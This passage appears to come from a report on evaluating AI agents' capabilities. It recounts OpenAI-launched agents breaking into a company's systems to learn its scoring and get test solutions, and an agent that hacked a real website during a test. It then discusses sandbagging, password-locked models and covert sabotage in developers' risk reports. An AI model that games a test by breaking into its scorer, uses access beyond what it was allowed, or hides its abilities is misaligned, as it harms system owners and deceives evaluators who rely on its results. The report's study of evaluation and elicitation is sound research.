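OpenAI and METR describe the outcome differently. OpenAI's first statement described the agents' aim as obtaining the test solutions, and OpenAI later wrote that they completed their objectives. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring system worked, and reports that by 13 July they still hadn't found a general way to cheat it. The break-in succeeded, but by METR's account it didn't give the agents what they were looking for.

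The test contributed to the attack. OpenAI found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some of the 198 were probably impossible, like some of the faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline.

The break-in is better documented than the misuse cases because the victim, the developer and outside investigators all published accounts. But the investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI withheld some details of how the main model was trained and limited verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. METR also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR warned that this may have made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated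 than they were.

OpenAI concluded that organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. The break-in supports that conclusion, and it involved a real company's systems, whereas AISI uses simulated networks. Generic weaknesses evidently didn't stop this group of agents from carrying out a long attack.

They could still hold back an agent working alone. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and let some of them reason far more than its products allow. The internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack had also been trained for persistence and teamwork. An attacker who can afford only a few agents, or must use a less persistent model, might still benefit greatly from a human partner.

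Other incidents from the same summer show what such a partner might catch. OpenAI (2026) described a test in which the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. A configuration error gave the agent internet access, and it used a basic security flaw to break into the real site, thinking the site was part of the test. A person who looked at the site might have noticed the mistake without knowing anything about security.

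The agents in the misuse cases may have been able to make the decisions that people made. Spies and criminals may want to choose for themselves what to steal and how much risk to take. Anthropic also found no cyber misuse of Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, so its 2026 cases show only how attackers divided the work with less capable ones.

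## Combining the tests to tell a knowledge deficit from an execution deficit

An evaluator who has to judge a model before its release may have little more to go on than a set of failed runs. No single test reliably explains a failure, but an evaluator who applies several of them to the same run, in order, can rule out explanations one at a time:

1. Check that the task is solvable and that the agent really tried to solve it.
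2. Find the step that seems to have ruined the run.
3. Restart the agent just before that step several times, without help.
4. Ask the model for the relevant knowledge in a new conversation.
5. Restart the agent with help that contains nothing about the subject.
6. Restart it with help that does.

Subject help comes last because an agent that succeeds after an expert's hint might also have succeeded after a simple reminder.

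Suppose an agent has to put a collection of eighteenth-century letters in chronological order. A letter from Paris is dated 10 March 1740, and the reply from London is dated 5 March. The agent puts the reply first, and the run fails. Britain still used the Julian calendar in 1740, which was 11 days behind the Gregorian calendar used in France, so the reply was written on 16 March by the French calendar.

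The evaluator first checks that the answer key allows for the two calendars and that a person with the same files could solve the task. The evaluator can also easily see whether the agent refused. But on a harmful task, a model may hold back without saying so. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists sandbagging and an aversion to harm among the reasons a model might underperform. A model that is holding back could fail every restart, answer the direct question wrongly and ignore every hint, just like a model that has no knowledge of the subject.

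According to Redwood Research, training a model to be purely helpful, including on some dangerous tasks, should remove a general aversion to harm, but it might not remove sandbagging on only a few important tests. Warning signs of such sandbagging would include a score far below the trend of earlier models, or wrong answers to easy questions from a model that solves harder ones.

Next, the evaluator restarts the agent just before it enters the two dates in its timeline. If the agent converts the London date in nine out of ten restarts, the original mistake was probably a slip. If it never does, the evaluator gives the model the two letters in a new conversation and asks which came first, without mentioning calendars. The reminder in step 5 could be "Check that every reply comes after the letter it answers", which takes no knowledge of history. The hint in step 6 could be "Britain and France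 used different calendars in 1740". The unaided restarts are the control for both kinds of help.

| Unaided restarts | Direct question | General reminder | Subject hint | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly succeed | Right | Not needed | Not needed | Execution deficit (a slip) |
| Fail | Right | Works | Not needed | Execution deficit that a novice could repair |
| Fail | Wrong | Doesn't work | Works | Knowledge deficit |
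| Fail | Right | Doesn't work | Works | Unclear: the model has the fact but doesn't see that it applies |
| Fail | Wrong | Works | Not needed | Unclear: the agent may have worked out the fact during the run |
| Fail | Right or wrong | Doesn't work | Doesn't work | Unclear: several obstacles, a poor hint or a faulty task |

A model that can explain the calendars when asked, but never takes them into account while sorting letters, is hard to classify. An evaluator could call this a knowledge deficit, because knowing when a fact matters is part of a historian's judgement, or could call it poor planning. The evaluator may not have to decide, because the practical question is who could give the model the hint it needs. A historian could but a novice couldn't, so the failure gives some reassurance about novices using the model and very little about historians using it.

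If the model answers the direct question wrongly but the reminder works, it may have lacked the fact at first and then inferred it from the letters. Missing knowledge is a weak barrier to misuse if the agent can work it out after a hint from anyone.

If no single fix works, the agent may have several problems at once, and fixing one still leaves it blocked by another. Even after a fix works, the agent may run into another problem later, so the evaluator should let it continue and repeat the procedure wherever it next gets stuck.

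### The two agents with equal scores

Step 3 distinguishes agents A and B, which each finish 7.7% of their 50-step tasks. When restarted at the step where the run failed, A passes it 95% of the time and B only 8%. Five restarts would usually be enough to tell them apart. If the evaluator treats the step as a real obstacle whenever the agent fails at least three of the five, the evaluator will be wrong about 0.1% of the time for A and 0.5% for B. Many real agents would fall somewhere between the two and need more restarts.

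The evaluator must score only the step, not the rest of the run. With 25 steps left, A would finish only 28% of its restarts (0.95^25), because it can slip on any of those steps. Someone who looked only at the final result might conclude that A struggles with a step it nearly always gets right.

B's 8% pass rate doesn't prove that it lacks knowledge, because it might be misusing the same program every time. The later tests show that it does lack knowledge. B gives the wrong answer in a new conversation, and a reminder to check its work leaves its pass rate at about 8%, but it nearly always passes the step once someone supplies the missing fact.

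### Correcting the score

Evaluators who find that a failure had a trivial cause must decide whether to change the agent's score. METR's 2024 rules allow a change in some cases. Evaluators first work on a development set, which is separate from the tasks that will count. There they fix all the spurious failures they find and try to fix the others. They stop when they have dealt with every major type of failure, or when they have dealt with the top five types and new ones keep appearing.

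Then they run the test tasks. They can correct spurious failures and any types of real failure they chose in advance, but they must leave the rest uncorrected. METR allows three kinds of correction: fixing the cause and rerunning the task, patching the failure and letting the agent continue from there, or counting the run as a success.

How evaluators handle interrupted runs can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and stops halfway through 50 of them to wait for an approval that nobody is there to give. It finishes 10 of the other 50. If the evaluators tell it not to wait and rerun the 50 interrupted tasks, it might finish 10 of those as well. If they instead type "go ahead" and let it continue, it might finish 15, because it has already completed the first half of each task.

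| Treatment of the 50 interrupted runs | Score |
|---|---|
| No correction | 10% |
| Fix and rerun | 20% |
| Patch and continue | 25% |
| Count as successes | 60% |

Counting all 50 as successes assumes that the agent would have made no further mistakes. The resulting score is far too high to describe the agent, but it can serve as an upper limit that takes little work to compute. The evaluators don't need to rerun anything if the developer would consider the model safe even at 60%, but they do if 60% would be alarming and 20% wouldn't.

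Evaluators with this much freedom could count almost anything as a success, and two teams could publish very different scores from the same transcripts. METR's first safeguard is to have evaluators use the development set to decide which failures, beyond the spurious ones, they will correct. An outside reviewer can then read the test transcripts. Evaluators also have to state that any safety margin they use is large enough to cover what better elicitation might add.

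METR suggests two further checks. Another team could later try to raise the score substantially. Evaluators could also test whether their procedure brings out the full ability of a password-locked model, which is trained to act less capable unless it receives a password.

These safeguards only partly answer the objection. METR's outside reviewer checks that each run still counted as a failure has an explanation and belongs to a permitted category. That guards against a score that is too low, which a developer keen to release a model might want, but it does much less to stop evaluators from counting too many successes. If the score is meant to describe the agent rather than set an upper limit, it seems necessary for a reviewer to apply the same scrutiny to the runs that evaluators turned into successes.

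A corrected score can also underestimate what a person could do with the agent, because it still counts some real failures that the person could fix, such as the agent forgetting the goal.

### Which score to publish

The case for publishing uncorrected end-to-end scores is that they involve less judgement. Other evaluators can reproduce them with the same model, scaffold and budget, and nobody can raise them by reinterpreting a transcript. They also suit thresholds that concern models acting alone. However, a developer could still deliberately lower them by choosing a bad scaffold.

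Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which has no settled method of measurement, but the same worry applies to a corrected score if outsiders can't see the corrections.

Corrected scores better reflect the risk of people misusing an agent, because an attacker who sees the agent waiting for approval will approve. End-to-end scores alone also wouldn't show how much more useful A is to a novice than B.

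Evaluators could reasonably publish both scores, with a list of the corrections and the knowledge each one requires. Readers who distrust a correction could then undo it. For harmful tasks, the transcripts may be too sensitive to publish, so an outside reviewer would have to check the list against the transcripts privately.

### What the EU code and company reports cover

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, sets out how developers should elicit the capabilities of the most advanced models. The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the law behind it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), that law has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement starts in August 2026.

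Developers who sign the code commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art, for example by adapting the computing budget, scaffold and tools, or by training the model further. Their elicitation must match the abilities of likely misusers and the way they expect others to use the model, including the scaffold and tools. Evaluation teams should have enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. They should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find and fix bugs and refusals that could make a model look less capable than it is. Independent evaluators must test the model too, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

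The support for fixing bugs and refusals covers much of step 1 of the procedure. The elicitation requirements don't oblige developers to determine whether the remaining failures come from missing knowledge or poor execution. The duty to match likely attackers could still be read as requiring that, because real attackers have been reviewing agents' results and redirecting them, so a developer that tested only an unaided agent would be testing something weaker than what those attackers have.

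Redwood Research proposes judging whether evaluators match attackers by comparing the two groups' labour and skills. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more of both than the lone terrorists it stands in for. But no team can stand in for all AI researchers, so evaluators have to repeat their tests as scaffolds and training methods improve. Repeating the tests is little use for a model whose weights are already public.

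Anthropic has cited its models' execution weaknesses in arguments for their safety. Anthropic (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk of sabotage, partly because of the model's weak reliability on very complex tasks, but admitted that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the model's ability to deceive. Anthropic's 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 cited limited reliability to argue that the model couldn't undermine the company's tests of the model's behaviour.

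A model that commits sabotage on its own acts without a human partner, so an execution deficit is a legitimate reason for reassurance about this risk. That reassurance may not last, though, as agents become more reliable or work in groups, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

Anthropic was less reassuring by August. Its *Risk Report* (2026) still claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but listed as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low.

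METR reviewed that estimate in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

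Limited capability is hard to identify in models this strong. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the August report covers, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions, which a partner might correct by pointing to the relevant sentence. On an open-ended research task, it also chose poorly which measures of success to use and which information to focus on. Those choices could reflect bad planning or weak scientific judgement, and METR would need something like steps 4 to 6 to tell which. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

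In May, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. In November, after receiving extensive non-public data from Anthropic, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

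Even a clear diagnosis may not oblige a company to act. According to a critic's list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.
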